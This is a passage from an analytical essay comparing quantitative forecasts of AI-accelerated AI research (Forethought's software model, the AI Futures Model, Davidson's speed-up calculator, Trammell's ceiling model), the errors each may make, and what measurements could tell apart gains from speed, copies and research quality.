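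Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The forecasters kept the model but selected the simulations that matched the new figure. Those simulations and several simpler extrapolations led them all to expect that AI will probably make human AI researchers obsolete during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

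Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, by Davidson, is a simpler tool for the case in which progress never becomes self-accelerating. It assumes that computing power keeps growing and that each automated researcher becomes more productive as training compute increases. The feedback loop then multiplies the speed-up by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − *r*). This term is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9, so even a forecast without an explosion depends heavily on how the forecaster converts quality into copies.

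| Forecast | Are speed, copies and quality separate? | What drives the result | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's software model | Speed and copies are separate in the first automated workforce. After that, every gain counts as copies. | Returns to research, and the distance to software's limits | About 60% for three years of progress in one, and 20% for ten |
| AI Futures Model, as used by Lifland and colleagues in November 2026 | Research taste is separate from coding labour | Improving taste, once AI does the coding | Human AI researchers probably obsolete in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
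| Davidson and colleagues' economic model | Not in its condition for explosive growth | Feedback between fields of research, and output reinvested in research | Infinite growth within six years in a simple simulation |
| Trammell's ceiling model | A ceiling limits useful parallel work. He discusses quality as a separate channel. | How fast the ceiling rises | No date. An explosion is still probable, but may come later |
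| Davidson's speed-up calculator | Copies and quality have separate terms, speed does not | Growth in computing power, and feedback too weak to accelerate | Software progress 3.3 times as fast and total progress 2.1 times, without an explosion |

None of these forecasts models the explosion as researchers merely thinking faster. Forethought comes closest by having its first automated researchers each think at 30 times human speed, but it applies this speedup only once, before the loop begins. Yudkowsky's complaint about models with "merely faster" minds applies to his own early essays and other versions of the speed argument, but hardly at all to current forecasts.

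It would be fairer to complain that the models merely add more researchers. Trammell writes that a larger researcher population is the main channel in most models of the loop so far. But Forethought's higher estimate of *r* includes a doubling for better minds, and the AI Futures Model would predict much less without improvements in taste. Economists are also aware of the gap, and Cunningham and colleagues list research taste and vision among the things they still need to model.

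### Errors in both directions

Forethought does not model the possibility that superhuman AI will find qualitatively new forms of progress, or that current methods will stop working soon after full automation. It concludes that it probably underestimates the chances of both very fast and very slow outcomes. It thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require either a major new paradigm or software improvements far beyond its estimated limits.

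A forecast that leaves out the quality of minds will predict progress that is too slow if better minds find kinds of improvement that more copies would miss. Treating a better mind as equivalent to a fixed number of copies corrects only part of this error, because that number may rise.

It would be premature to blame the failure of the August forecasts on this error in the treatment of quality. Progress was faster than expected, but those forecasts already treated taste separately. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations, including wrong parameter values and mistakes in the model's structure, and did not reach a strong conclusion.

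Assuming unlimited returns to copies causes the opposite error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a constant parallel penalty to forecast technological progress in general, but it cites a reason from Trammell to doubt that the penalty is constant. A rapidly growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided work first. The remaining work would be harder to divide, so λ would fall as the population grew.

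Suppose that λ falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over twenty doublings in the copies run, with β still at 0.25. The loop stops accelerating after about ten doublings, when the pace is only 21% above its starting value. After twenty, the pace is almost back to its starting value, whereas with a constant λ it would have doubled. The loop never reaches infinity. The twenty doublings take 17.6 times as long as the first, compared with 14.7 times for a constant λ, so the difference in elapsed time is modest.

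A fall in λ after automation causes a larger forecast error than a λ that was always low, because estimates of *r* from past growth already reflect a low λ but not a later fall.

The two errors could cancel, as Davidson hopes they roughly do in Forethought's model, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally large or to appear at the same time. Copies could run short of separate tasks within weeks, before minds had become much better, or a new design could arrive early and make the number of copies almost irrelevant. Neither error has much effect on forecasts of the first thousandfold improvement, but forecasts of superintelligence usually depend on much larger improvements.

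### What observers should measure

The overall pace of progress is not enough to identify its cause. METR estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up overall. If half of progress comes from software and hardware contributes as much as before, software is improving 2.4 times as fast. With Forethought's exponents, that could reflect a workforce about 19 times as large or researchers thinking 5.8 times as fast. The selected simulations of the AI Futures Model suggest that better research taste could also explain it, since in the median one AI already had the taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026.

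Each interpretation fits the same observation but implies a different forecast. If copies produced the gain, the next gain depends on finding more work that they can do in parallel, whereas if taste produced it, progress may continue even when extra copies are useless. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on where the gains come from and how long they can last.

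Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages that observers can study separately:

- how much research labour a company gains, allowing for its quality, from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- how far that labour increases total research effort, given the computing power available for experiments;
- how many further points the effort produces.

He thinks the evidence from Anthropic makes the first stage look much stronger than he had expected, and the other two slightly stronger. He concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought, but that it "could still go either way". But his first stage combines speed, copies and quality, so telling them apart would take further measurements.

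If speed is the main driver, observers should time whole research projects. The number of words an AI system writes each second is a poor predictor of how soon its research will finish. The length of the longest chain of dependent steps, the waiting time in each project, and the length of the shortest training run that still produces a better successor would be more useful. A company could test the effect of speed by running the same project with the same model on faster and slower chips. If doubling the speed of thought shortens the project by only a tenth, further gains in speed will not sustain an explosion.

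For copies, the important measurement is how λ changes as the workforce grows. Trammell's proposed experiment would measure this, especially if it used groups of agents much larger than those companies use now. Companies could also record how often their agents duplicate one another's experiments, since a rise would be an early warning that adding copies was about to stop helping.

Measuring quality requires comparing minds while keeping their number, speed and experiment budget the same. An evaluator could give an older and a newer model the same past results, ask each to choose the next ten experiments, and run all of them to see which model's choices taught more. Comparing several generations of model would show whether the exchange rate is rising or falling. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preliminary results from P-Zero Research's evaluation of research taste put Claude Opus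 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. These tasks leave out some of the most important judgements, such as whether a whole line of research is worth pursuing.

Forecasters who combine everything into one quantity need fewer measurements, but they still have to separate feedback from other causes of rapid progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this ratio is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades over successive cycles, even if progress is fast for other reasons. Estimating the ratio requires data on how well improvements carry over into the next system and how long each development cycle takes.

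These data would have to come from more than one company. According to the same work, improvements shared between organisations can make the field self-amplifying even when no single company is. An audit of Anthropic or OpenAI alone could therefore find that the company's internal loop was too weak to accelerate, while published methods and copied techniques sustained a loop across the field.
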